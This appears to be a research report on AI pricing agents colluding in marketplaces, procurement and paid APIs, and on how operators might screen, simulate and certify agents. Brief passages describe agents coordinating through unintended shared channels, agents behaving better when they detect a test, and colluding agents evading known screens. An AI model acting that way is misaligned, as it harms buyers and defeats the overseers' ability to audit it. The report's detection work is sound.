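The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025, in which RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Under the proposed terms, RealPage's software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train it must be at least a year old. Data that old are of little use for detecting a competitor's recent rent cut, though landlords can still look at advertised rents. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competing landlords'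 prices.

Two states passed broader rules in October 2025. New York bans landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that combines data from several owners. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices. Neither law clearly applies to two sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high by watching each other, because there may be no pooled data, agreement or pressure.

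The focus on private data may also be too narrow for the petrol and Amazon cases, where software relied heavily on public prices. Authorities are becoming less confident that any type of information exchange is harmless, and OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) reports that recent research challenges the assumption that some forms always carry little risk.

Italy's competition authority examined airlines' pricing software on routes to Sicily and Sardinia and closed the case in December 2025 without finding that the software had produced collusive prices. In Brazil, CADE is still investigating nearly identical fares at two airlines, GOL and LATAM. Both airlines say they set fares independently, and the case does not centre on a common software vendor. Oliveira Neto points out that this makes the case harder to investigate than Aprix, because similar fares may simply reflect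 similar costs and demand.

### Language-model agents in use

There is much less field evidence on language-model agents. In the CMA's March 2026 review of research on AI and collusion, the real-world studies were those of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers, while the evidence on language-model pricing agents came from simulations. The CMA also thought that current use of AI agents might be modest, despite growing investment. The lack of field studies is therefore weak evidence about whether such agents would collude if many firms used them to set prices.

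*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes AI agents that coordinated during safety tests by writing to shared online spaces that nobody had intended as message channels.

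## Which of these conditions can be observed in agent marketplaces, negotiation and paid APIs

Researchers who study collusion usually set the market's conditions themselves, but an operator about to open an agent marketplace has to estimate them from registration forms, software settings and trial runs. For each condition, the table gives a suggested measurement and a rating of the evidence that the condition matters for AI agents.

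| Property | Expected effect on collusion | What to measure | Who holds the data | Evidence for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent firms | More firms, less collusion | Firms that compete for the same order | Operator | Fairly strong |
| Software vendors | More vendors, less collusion | Share of sales priced by the largest vendor's software | Vendors, sellers | Suggestive field studies |
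| Commonest model | Depends on the model | Share of sellers that run on it | Sellers, vendors, model providers | Mixed |
| Visibility of rivals' prices | Faster, more collusion if agents react to price cuts | Time from a price change until a rival's agent can read it | Operator, or anyone if prices are public | Strong theory, few tests |
| Repricing interval | Shorter, more collusion if prices are visible | Each seller's usual time between price changes | Operator | Strong theory, mixed field results |
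| Message channels and shared writable spaces | More channels, more collusion | Every place where one seller's agent can write and another's can read | Operator, agent developers | Many cases, few controlled comparisons |
| Lasting memory and identity | Longer, more collusion | Past rounds an agent can read; share of deals between repeat partners | Developers for memory, operator for identity | Moderate, from few models |
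| Cost of entry | Higher, more collusion | Fees and days before a first sale; new sellers' share of sales | Operator | Theory only |
| Horizon in agents' instructions | Longer, more collusion | Prompt wording; how long the agent runs; how its owner judges it | Sellers, vendors | Mixed |
| Size and regularity of orders | Small and regular, more collusion | Largest order divided by a typical order | Operator, buyers | Mostly theory |
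| Contact in several markets | More contact, more collusion | Number of product categories in which the same two sellers meet | Operator | Theory only |
| Rewards for mutual approval | More reward, more collusion | Whether agents gain by approving each other; who picks the checker | Whoever sets the rewards | Strong in a few experiments |

Some of these measurements need a trial. To find shared writable spaces, an operator can have one seller's test agent put a random word into every field it can edit, such as product descriptions and file names, then check where a rival's test agent can read it. This would also find spaces that nobody intended as message channels. The operator can measure the visibility delay by timing how long a test price takes to reach the rival's agent.

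The horizon is harder to measure because firms keep their prompts private, and it isn't clear which wording matters. Small changes in wording moved prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. But in Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after adjusting for those sellers' higher asking prices. An operator may learn more from facts such as how long an agent runs than from the text of its prompt.

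### Why 50 sellers may not be 50 independent sellers

If 50 sellers rent their pricing agents from one vendor, that vendor chooses the model, writes the default prompt and decides how the agents respond to a price cut. A single update can change all 50 sellers' behaviour at once. But the sellers keep their own profits and may be able to override the software, so they aren't a single seller.

The effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, shows the difference. It equals the ordinary count when all shares are equal. Suppose there are 50 sellers of the same size. Thirty use vendor A's agents, ten use vendor B's, and ten wrote their own. Both vendors' agents and five of the self-written ones run on one language model, and the other five run on a second.

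| Counted by | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 50 firms with 2% each | 50 |
| Software vendor | 60%, 20% and ten with 2% each | 2.5 |
| Language model | 90% and 10% | 1.2 |

An operator should report all three numbers, because none predicts collusion on its own. Fifty separate firms would need a discount factor of 0.98 to sustain a high price in the basic model. If vendor A's software set one price for its 30 clients, those clients would no longer undercut one another, but the other 20 sellers could still undercut them. A shared language model is weaker evidence than a shared vendor, since Lee's four GPT sellers all used the same one and never settled on a price.

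How diverse a public agent registry looks depends on whether one compares the agents' owners or their descriptions. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets (blockchain accounts) owned 58.5% of registered agents on Ethereum but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. BNB Smart Chain therefore looks far more diverse by ownership, but two text templates accounted for 85.2% of its agents with a usable description. Shared text is a good reason to check whether the agents also share software, but it doesn't prove that they do.

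Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found a similar gap in payments through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. On the Base blockchain, it took 112 wallets to account for more than half of the payments, but only three operators once the researchers grouped wallets that appeared to belong together.

They also studied the 129 accounts that relay these payments. By a standard concentration measure, the relayers looked like about 34 equal competitors, although one company handled 64% of payments. The accounts ranked fourth to twelfth each carried between 3.24% and 3.26% of the traffic, and independent businesses would hardly ever have such similar shares. An operator could check sellers' market shares for the same pattern.

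Wallets can also make a market look more concentrated than it is. One address on Base received 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well agents spend money, the simulated sellers set different prices but shared one receiving wallet. A marketplace that signs a contract with each seller has better information than a blockchain observer if it also asks who supplies the seller's software.

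### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

Whether an operator can get answers to such questions depends on who governs the agents. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute published a framework with three tiers, based on the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

- **Singular governance:** one organisation deploys every agent, so it can inspect all the prompts, models and logs. A company whose agents check each other's code is an example.
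- **Federated governance:** several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as in most marketplaces. The operator sees what passes between agents and can require more disclosure by contract.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and observers have only the traces that agents leave in public.

The framework links algorithmic collusion in federated systems to three risk factors: mixed motives, substrate coupling and adaptation pressure. Agents have mixed motives when they share an interest in a task succeeding but disagree about how to divide the gains. Substrate coupling is Reid and colleagues' term for the way agents may affect one another through a shared environment. Adaptation pressure arises when repeated dealings reward whichever strategy extracts the most value, whether or not the agents' principals approve of it. For open environments,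 the framework adds the danger that informal habits become fixed and outlast the agents that started them.

These factors help explain how collusion could arise, but an operator can't use them to judge which of two marketplaces is riskier, because almost every market with competing sellers has mixed motives and every market with visible prices has some coupling. The table's measurements are more specific. For example, visible prices and writable spaces are two forms of coupling, and a public record of old prices is one way a habit can persist after the agents that started it have left.

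The framework treats a shared model as a cause of shared errors and false agreement, but doesn't list it among the factors behind collusion. Lee's experiments suggest that the choice of model is also one of those factors. Reid and colleagues explain that in a federated system, a firm can't see which models its counterparties use unless the rules require disclosure, and in an open environment it can't verify what they tell it. Colluding sellers have no reason to volunteer this information, so Reid and colleagues want the shared rules to require monitoring and data-sharing.

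In open environments, one party can also pose as many separate sellers (a Sybil attack). When this happens, counting sellers overstates the number of competitors.

### Two marketplaces

Project Deal was a small federated market. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the agents of 69 employees $100 each to spend. The employees explained what they wanted to buy and sell in interviews of under ten minutes. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without asking the employees for approval. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

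Two of the properties in the table make collusion more likely. All the agents in that version ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and every agent could write in a channel that the others could read. But the market lasted a week and most goods were one-offs, such as a broken folding bike or a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, so a seller had few direct rivals and no later sales to protect.

Repeat dealing was also unlikely. Each agent took part in an average of 5.4 of the 186 deals. If agents found partners at random, even an agent's first deal would have had only about a 6% chance of being followed by another with the same partner. In the earlier bargaining example, two agents would go easy on each other only if that chance was at least 35%. The market therefore looks low-risk despite its single model and open channel.

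Hiding agents' names might not hide which model they run on. In the ping-pong ball sale, the buyer's agent identified itself as Claude and mentioned that it could spend up to $5. The seller's agent welcomed a sale to "a fellow Claude". This did no harm, as the offer was only $3, but both agents now knew they ran on the same model, and the seller's agent knew the buyer's limit.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two versions, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. For the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Before launching a market, an operator could use the same method to test whether a different mix of models raises prices.

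Participants didn't notice the difference. They rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A marketplace operator who relies on complaints might therefore miss a modest overcharge.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, that is closer to ordinary retail. In its larger version, 100 customer agents order from 300 business agents. Agents can send text, propose orders, pay and collect messages, but only customer agents can search. The search results list names and descriptions, and customer agents learn prices by asking.

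A business's agent in this market has no list of rivals or their prices, which should make collusion harder. This protection might be incomplete, because the published specification lets an agent message any recipient whose identifier it has, including another business. An operator using this design could block messages between businesses.

Each order also had far fewer than 300 competing sellers, because the researchers generated about three candidate businesses for each customer's request, and most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses that a search returned. The number of sellers that make an offer for the same order is a better measure of competition.

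Customers' agents also tended to take the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and setting, and almost never chose the third. This can keep prices high without collusion. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and 80% of customers' agents accept the first offer at any price up to the customer's limit. If each seller's offer comes first half the time, each can charge the limit and still sell to 40% of all customers. Each can therefore earn at least 40% of the monopoly profit however low the other's price is, so together they earn at least 80% of it.

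In this example, the buyers' bias reduces the gain from undercutting and the loss from a price war in equal proportion, so the critical discount factor stays at one half. An operator that measured only prices could easily mistake the effect of this bias for collusion between sellers.

Bansal and colleagues didn't test collusion, because their agents had no history of dealings to learn from. They suggest adding repeated interaction. An operator could then give sellers a memory, a feed of rivals' prices and a message channel, one at a time, to see which addition raises prices.

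### A procurement negotiation

Some companies already automate their side of procurement negotiations. Reid and colleagues describe agents from Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, while people still negotiate for the suppliers. Freight companies use similar agents from HappyRobot to agree on rates with carriers, most of which are represented by people.

Suppose the suppliers adopt agents too, and three suppliers compete each year to sell packaging to a retailer. The retailer knows who bids, what they quote and how large each order is. It doesn't know whether their agents share a vendor or a model, what their prompts include about future profit, or how much memory the agents have. It could ask for this information in the tender documents, but the answers would be hard to check.

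Holding the tender only once a year won't prevent collusion between three patient suppliers. At 10% interest, the basic model allows up to 11 sellers to collude with annual rounds, and up to four with three-year contracts. Keeping quotes private protects the retailer better. But if its agent shows one supplier a rival's lower quote to get a discount, that supplier learns who undercut it. Telling losing bidders the winning price has the same effect.

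Suppliers that also compete in other regions or product lines could avoid pursuing each other's customers. The retailer sees only its own tenders, so a trade association or competition authority may be better placed to notice this.

The retailer also has to consider its own agent. A standing supply relationship makes repeat dealing likely, so the retailer lacks the safeguard that Project Deal had. If the retailer rewards its agent for closing deals quickly, both sides' agents may gain by bargaining less hard. A better measure of the agent's performance would be the price it gets relative to outside quotes.

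Counting by vendor also matters on the buying side. If one vendor's agents negotiate for several large retailers, suppliers may face a single bargaining strategy from customers that are supposed to compete for their goods. Any collusion among these buyers would push down the prices suppliers receive.

### Paid APIs

When an agent requests a paid service through x402, the server replies with a price and payment terms. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a company called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain. Card networks are a poor fit for very small payments because of their fixed fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a $0.30 fee, which would use up almost all of a $0.31 payment.

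Two of the table's properties seem to favour collusion here. Rivals can see prices quickly and for free. When Ling and colleagues sent requests to 910 advertised services without paying, 474 replied with a live payment demand, and a rival's agent could do the same every minute. Discounts are also hard to keep secret, because the blockchain shows how much each recipient gets and the main catalogue lists recipients' addresses. However, a smaller payment is not always a sign of a discount, since it might reflect a smaller order.

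Orders are tiny and can be very regular. In one task in *Agent Money Benchmark*, all 12 tested combinations of model and settings bought the same two share prices and two company filings, for three cents in total. A single order of that size would not tempt a seller to break a collusive understanding.

Easy entry makes collusion less likely, and listing a service costs little. But the number of listings overstates the number of working competitors. In June 2026, the main catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, and 249 of those had ever earned at least $10. Two websites had generated 77% of the listings.

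The market is also much smaller than it appears from its payment counts. Base recorded about 137 million x402 payments, worth $44 million, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. Ling and colleagues found that 85% of these payments either moved in a closed loop or stayed within a group of linked accounts. At most $20.3 million could be genuine trade, and they could trace only about $188,000 to a named service. Collusion over these sums would do little harm today, and the data are a poor guide to how a mature market would behave.

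Large payment companies are nevertheless preparing for growth. Dautner (2026, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*) reports that the x402 Foundation began formal operations under the Linux Foundation in July 2026, with American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe among its backers. PayPal joined the foundation's governing board in November, according to EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation*. Protocols competing with x402 include Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs.

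Companies are also developing identity systems for agents. Forkast reports that Visa has an Agentic Directory and an Agent Score. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* describes an American Express kit from April 2026 that includes agent registration. PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026) reports that in October the payments company Circle and the identity company Proof announced a joint demonstration of open identity and payment protocols.

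ERC-8004, the blockchain registry system that Xiong and colleagues studied, had about 173,000 registered agents by mid-May 2026. Only about 12,000 of them had both a valid registration file and a declared service, calculated from the study's percentages. An owner can transfer an agent's identity to someone else, so an agent registered long ago may now belong to a different business.

Who could apply the table depends on who can see the transactions in these systems. Three facilitators handled 71% of x402 payments in mid-May 2026, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), so a few companies could see much of that trade. Forkast describes a common arrangement in consumer shopping in which agents search and compare while the merchant's own site completes the sale. Under that arrangement, no single company would see both the offers an agent rejected and the price its principal paid.

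### Information that helps buyers and colluding sellers

Public prices let buyers' agents find the cheapest seller, but also let sellers notice a rival's price cut. A marketplace could send each buyer all the quotes and show sellers none, but a seller's agent can pose as a buyer. The marketplace might require a signed purchase authorisation, like those in AP2, before it releases a quote, so a seller would have to buy from a rival to monitor its prices. That would be expensive for a $20,000 server, but if an API costs one cent per call, checking it every minute would cost only $14.40 a day.

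In the basic model, a month's delay in what sellers see still allows 126 patient sellers to collude. Delays may work better against agents that run for only a few days, or against sellers that struggle to work out who cut a price.

Lasting identity has a similar drawback. Reid and colleagues point out that reputation systems depend on it, because a dishonest agent can otherwise return under a new name. But colluding sellers can also use it to work out whom to punish, and bargaining agents can use it to work out whom to treat gently. As a compromise, the operator could know each agent's real identity while rival agents see a new name for every deal. An agent could still prove facts about its record with the cryptographic methods that Reid and colleagues recommend for claims such as having sufficient funds. The facts would have to be broad, such as a rating above 4.5, because an exact score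 and number of deals could identify the seller.

Colluding sellers could use a poorly designed reputation system to punish a price-cutter without lowering their own prices, which is normally what makes a price war costly to start. ERC-8004 stops owners from rating their own agents but not their rivals' agents, and it accepts enormous negative scores. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would cut the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero. Manipulating a reputation typically cost between about 0.3 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain.

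The ERC-8004 specification also lets reviewers record an agent's revenue in a rating, and 732 ratings on Base did so. These figures are too easy to fake to be reliable, but a registry that verified them would give sellers the kind of information that the lysine cartel collected through a trade association. A registry could avoid this by accepting quality ratings but not revenue figures.

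## How well a screen based on these conditions would work

Competition authorities have tried since the 1990s to predict where human firms will collude. Their discouraging results are the best available guide to how well a structural screen would work in agent marketplaces.

### The record of structural screens

In 2006, the Dutch competition authority began ranking industries by their risk of collusion and examining the top 20 more closely each year. According to the OECD's *Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens to Detect Cartels* (2013), the authority often lacked the data for this closer examination. A new version of the ranking in 2011 scored about 500 industries on nine measures, such as concentration, imports and the number of trade associations. It overlapped well with the cartels that other countries had found, but only weakly with other measures of competition.

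In a 2005 study for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, Grout and Sonderegger compared industries with and without known cartels. According to the OECD's *Serial Offenders* (2015), they found known cartels more common in large, concentrated and growing industries, and less common where sales fluctuated. Most measures of entry barriers had no clear effect. A later study of 131 Japanese manufacturing industries also found cartels less common where sales fluctuated, but more common where demand was growing slowly or shrinking. It found no clear effect of concentration on whether an industry had a cartel. Growth would therefore raise a risk score based on the British study and lower one based on the Japanese study.

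Broad industry categories probably cause some of a screen's errors. Grout and Sonderegger's method ranked telecommunications among the industries most prone to collusion, but that category covers fixed lines, mobile phones and many local markets. A marketplace operator can avoid this problem by scoring a single product category with a known list of sellers.

The US Federal Trade Commission tried a different method in 1998. It looked for industries whose prices had risen while their output was flat and they were still in recession, and identified about 600. It examined 25 of these and found an innocent explanation for 22.

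Harrington (2015), in *Thoughts on Why Certain Markets Are More Susceptible to Collusion*, expects structural screens to raise many false alarms. He imagines an "ideal" market for collusion, with two firms, identical products, high entry barriers and visible prices. Any structural screen would flag it, but he suspects that only a small fraction of such markets have cartels. The firms must also want to collude and manage to switch together from competing to colluding. A manager's bonus, the company's culture or a recent fall in profits may affect whether they want to, and a screen rarely has data on these.

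Agents may be easier to predict than human managers. Emergent collusion doesn't require anyone to decide to break the law, so the reluctance that prevents collusion in many markets well suited to it may be missing. An agent's model, prompt and learning method are also easier to inspect than a manager's motives, at least for someone with access to them. But the screen has to include these features. A screen that ignored the model would have given all of Lee's single-model markets the same score, although their results were very different.

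### Why known cartels are a poor sample

Chemicals accounted for 27 of the European Commission's 65 cartel decisions between 2000 and 2013. In a survey of 22 developing countries, eight had successfully prosecuted a cement cartel. In Harrington's view, the most striking pattern is that cartels are most common where buyers choose almost entirely on price. Competition in such markets pushes prices down towards cost, so firms have the most to gain from ending it. A marketplace where buyers' agents pick the cheapest offer would fit this description.

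A screen based on known cartels can misjudge risk, because some kinds of cartel are discovered more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 concentrated markets have a cartel, and so do 20 of 100 markets with many firms. If authorities discover 10% of the cartels in concentrated markets and 40% of those in markets with many firms, because more people know about the larger cartels, they will find two in the first group and eight in the second. A screen built on those ten cases would rate markets with many firms as four times as risky, although the true risk is the same.

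*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) gives detection bias as one reason why studies find no simple link between concentration and cartels. It also suggests that collusion keeps weak firms in business, which makes a market look less concentrated. Studying cartels that were legal is one way to avoid the detection bias. Of 151 British industries in a study of the 1950s, 71 had registered agreements that restricted competition. Collusion became more common as concentration rose, then less common at the highest levels.

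That dip may not apply to agents. If it occurred because a few dominant firms could keep prices high without an agreement, those industries were colluding tacitly, which a screen for agent marketplaces should also catch.

Cartels last about five years on average, but many break up within a year and some survive for decades. A sample taken at a single moment therefore over-represents the long-lived ones. If half of all cartels lasted six months and half lasted nine and a half years, the long-lived ones would make up 95% of those operating on a given day. A screen trained on such a sample would be fitted to the conditions that keep cartels going, which may differ from the conditions that start them.

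Harrington argues that a fair test would require an authority to investigate markets with low scores as well as high ones. It is hard to justify spending investigators' time on markets that look innocent. With AI agents, an operator could simulate a random sample of markets from both groups and compare the screen's scores with how the agents behaved.

Authorities that use structural screens mostly use them to choose which markets to examine. Such screens are cheap and rely largely on public data, and a cartel is unlikely to invite new competitors just to lower its score. But a high score gives no information about what the firms have done, so the OECD recommends following it with a behavioural screen.

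### How accurate behavioural screens are

One common behavioural screen looks for prices that hardly move. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of prices divided by their average. Harrington and Imhof, in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, give the example of a cartel that sold frozen perch to the US military. The coefficient was 0.022 while the cartel operated and 0.095 afterwards. The sellers' costs also varied less during the cartel, but the difference was much smaller than for prices.

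This screen works only when sellers' costs change. In most of the experiments with language models, costs were constant, so sellers at the competitive price could hold it as steadily as sellers at a high one. A live marketplace would provide a better test whenever the price of something all sellers use, such as computing power, rises or falls, because competing agents should then change their prices, while colluding agents might not.

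Other screens look for unnatural bids. In a rigged tender, the firms that have agreed to lose often bid safely above the chosen winner. In one Swiss case, the lowest of six bids was 36,800 francs below the next, while the gaps between the losing bids were only about 3,600 to 6,100 francs. The Swiss competition authority used patterns like this to identify a suspicious group of road builders, opened an investigation in 2013 and fined the firms three years later.

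Machine learning can combine many such patterns. Huber and Imhof trained models on Swiss construction tenders that were known to be rigged or competitive, and correctly classified 84% of 584 tenders. But every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020) added simulated honest bids to test the effect of outsiders. An older method with fixed cut-offs recognised only 15% of rigged tenders when each contained three honest bids. The machine-learning method's accuracy fell as low as 72%. Calculating the patterns separately for every group of three or four bidders kept accuracy between 77% and 86%.

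The improved method was less accurate, at between 67% and 84%, on two real cartels that had sometimes faced outsiders. Wallimann and colleagues think the cartel members sometimes bid more competitively when they expected an outsider, a reaction that the simulated honest bids could not provoke.

*Public procurement cartels*, by Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, reports the broadest test. They used public contract data on 73 proven cartels in seven European countries, training models on some of the contracts and testing them on others.

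| Contracts in the test | Accuracy of the best models |
|---|---|
| From a single cartel that the model had trained on | 93–97% |
| From the 73 cartels, mixed at random | 84% |
| From cartels left out of the training data | about 72% |
| From a country left out of the training data | 69–71% |

The last two rows match the situation of an authority looking for unknown cartels. Those figures are less impressive given that a model that always answered "no cartel" would have been right for 58% of the labelled contracts. The competitive contracts came from the same firms after an investigation had begun, so the models may partly have learned to tell earlier years from later ones.

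In agent marketplaces, a collusion detector trained on only one kind of agent may be unreliable for other kinds. For example, a model trained on the price histories of colluding Gemini sellers might not detect collusion between Q-learning programs, which react to price cuts quite differently.

### What a flag is worth

A screen can classify most markets correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 agent markets collude, and a screen flags 80% of these and 10% of the competitive markets. It flags 40 colluding markets and 95 competitive ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

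A second screen with the same error rates can help, depending on how the operator combines the two and whether the screens make the same mistakes.

| Rule for flagging a market | Colluding markets flagged (of 50) | Competitive markets flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen flags it | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both flag it, with unrelated errors | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
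| Both flag it, but half of the first screen's false flags also fool the second | 32 | about 48 | 40% |
| Either flags it, with unrelated errors | 48 | about 180 | 21% |

Two screens with unrelated errors are hard to find. A structural screen flags markets with stable demand, and stable demand also keeps competitive prices steady, so a screen for steady prices would often wrongly flag the same markets. A simulation of the agents would be a better second test because it uses different evidence.

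The same arithmetic applies to real screens. In the random mix of contracts, Fazekas and colleagues' best model caught 81% of the cartel contracts and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. About 80% of its flags were right, partly because 42% of the labelled contracts came from cartels. If only 5% of contracts were rigged and the error rates stayed the same, about 26% of its flags would be right.

Nobody knows what share of agent markets would collude. The 5% figure may be right for human firms, which risk fines and prison, but agents often reached high prices in experiments without being asked to. If 300 of the 1,000 markets colluded, 77% of the first screen's flags would be correct. An operator could estimate the share by simulating a random sample of its own markets before deciding how much to trust a flag.

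Repeated screening also increases the share of competitive markets that are wrongly flagged. If a screen wrongly flags 10% of competitive markets each month, and its errors are unrelated from month to month, it will flag 72% of them at least once a year. An operator that screens continuously should therefore require a pattern to last before flagging a market, or set a stricter cut-off.

How many false flags are acceptable depends on the response to a flag. An authority that raids an innocent firm does real damage, while an operator that runs a simulation after a false flag mostly wastes computing time and so can tolerate more of them.

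### Running the agents in a copy of the market

An operator can come close to rebuilding a market with the same software agents and running it 100 times before any buyer has overpaid, which an authority can't do with a cement market and its managers.

Sellers would connect the agents they plan to use, with the same prompts, memory and tools, to a copy of the marketplace. They could keep their prompts private, because the operator only has to send each agent market data and receive its prices. The operator would choose the costs and the simulated buyers, so it could calculate the competitive and monopoly prices exactly. It should record prices as well as profits, since sellers that charge far too much can still have a low profit index.

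Once prices settle, the operator would force one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, to see whether the others punish it. The operator should also force longer cuts, because the 2026 audit of Q-learning sellers found profitable deviations that a one-round cut had not revealed.

Next, the operator would rerun the market with one condition changed, for example by closing the message channel, delaying the price feed, erasing the agents' memories or replacing one seller's model. If prices fall only when the channel is closed, the channel is the likely cause. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests auditing agents already in use in a similar way, by replaying past episodes under different conditions and checking whether coordination survives with less communication.

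Such comparisons take more runs than most of the experiments had. An operator needs about 39 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that closing a channel cuts the share of colluding runs from 50% to 20%. Ruling out rare collusion takes even more runs. If agents collude in 5% of runs, a set of 20 runs will show no collusion 36% of the time. It takes 59 runs without collusion to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

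The cost of a simulation depends on how much market time it covers. A year of hourly prices has 8,760 rounds. With four sellers and a cost of one cent per decision, one run would cost about $350 and 39 runs about $13,700. That is affordable for a large marketplace but not for every small product category, so a structural screen would still help choose which markets to simulate.

Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of conditions. In the experiments on mutual checking, erasing both agents' memories ended collusion for good only if the reward had also stopped. Testing all 32 combinations of five on/off conditions would take 1,248 runs, at 39 runs per combination. A design that needs fewer runs sets each condition at random in every run, then uses all the runs to estimate each condition's effect and the most plausible interactions.

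### What a simulation would miss

The operator can test only the agents it has. A new seller may arrive with an untested model, and Lee's results suggest that one such change could raise or lower prices substantially. The operator could test each agent against a standard panel of opponents, such as a simple undercutting program, a Q-learning seller and several common language models. This would not cover every group of sellers, but it might show which agents raise prices in many different groups.

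Test results also go out of date, because the provider may update an agent's model or the seller may rewrite its prompt after the test. To detect either change, the operator could regularly send each agent the same set of market situations and check whether its prices had shifted. If they had clearly shifted, the operator would run a new simulation.

An agent might also notice that it is in a test and behave better than it would with real customers. Or a seller could submit a well-behaved agent for the test and use a different one in the market. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing at random times, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Using real product names and past customer requests would make the simulation harder to recognise. The operator could compare each agent's simulated prices with its first weeks of live prices, and stop relying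 on the simulation if the live prices are much higher under similar conditions.

Simulations would still differ from real markets in some ways even if no agent noticed. Simulated buyers may switch sellers more readily than real ones, and collusion may take a long time to develop. Margins at German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after both local stations had adopted pricing software. Idowu and colleagues propose a small live trial between simulation and full use, which would catch some of these problems while exposing few buyers.

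### Certifying agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the 2026 paper whose example market appears earlier, proposes certifying agents on their observed behaviour. This makes more sense than relying on how a seller describes its agent or how the agent describes itself. ChatGPT said it would not help a seller collude, but agents running on a model from the same company kept prices high.

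The pass mark would be hard to set. The paper assumes that all profit above the competitive level is collusion, so an agent would fail even if its extra profit came from rivals that were badly designed or slow to change their prices. A certifier concerned only with high prices might accept this, but one that wanted to identify collusion would also have to test responses to price cuts.

A certificate for a single agent could also give false assurance, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can stay high even when one seller's algorithm is certified. A safer certificate would cover only stated conditions, including the model version, the opponents the agent faced and the information available to it. The certificate should lapse when any of these changes, which for language models could be every few months.

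### What a flag could trigger

Idowu and colleagues recommend matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak flag would bring closer monitoring, and a stronger one would bring an audit and limits on communication. Only strong evidence would lead to sanctions, which range from lower reputation scores to temporary or permanent exclusion.

Banning an agent alone would achieve little, because its owner can register a slightly changed copy under a new name. The operator could penalise the seller instead, but emergent collusion by definition involves no instruction from the seller. A fair rule might require sellers to replace or adjust a flagged agent, and penalise those that refuse. This would give them a reason to fix collusion that currently makes them money.

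The operator could also change the market without blaming anyone. The European Commission took this approach with container shipping companies, which had been publicly announcing future price rises. It imposed no fines but made them stop announcing increases they weren't bound to make. An agent marketplace could delay its price feed or restrict messages between sellers, ideally after confirming in simulation that the change would lower prices.

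Another option is to reward sellers for undercutting the others. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices. In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, platforms could use such rules to lower prices, but might have to take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. Idowu and colleagues describe a related proposal by Banerjee, which guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others respond by cutting theirs.

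Such a guarantee could work by raising the critical discount factor. In the basic two-seller market, if the guarantee replaces half of the collusive profit that a cheater loses in the price war, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it replaces all of that profit, the threshold rises to 1, and no seller that values later profit even slightly less than present profit would keep colluding. In theory, the promise alone restores competition, so the platform never has to pay.

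Rivals also match price cuts when they are competing, so the platform might pay for normal competition. Sellers could take turns colluding and claiming the guarantee. The guarantee also works only if agents respond to it, and a program that has stopped experimenting may never try the price cut that has become safe.

Agents could also report one another. If a seller's agent receives a proposal to fix prices, it could forward the message to the operator for a reward. The operator can check the report against its own message log, which reduces the risk of false accusations. Reporting wouldn't help with tacit collusion, since there is no message to forward.

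### Gaming a known screen

The US Justice Department once screened public tenders for identical bids. Bidders found out and began submitting bids that were nearly identical, and the department dropped the programme. Harrington and Imhof are more optimistic about most behavioural screens, because avoiding detection costs a cartel money. It can raise prices slowly to avoid suspicion, but it gains nothing from colluding if it never raises them.

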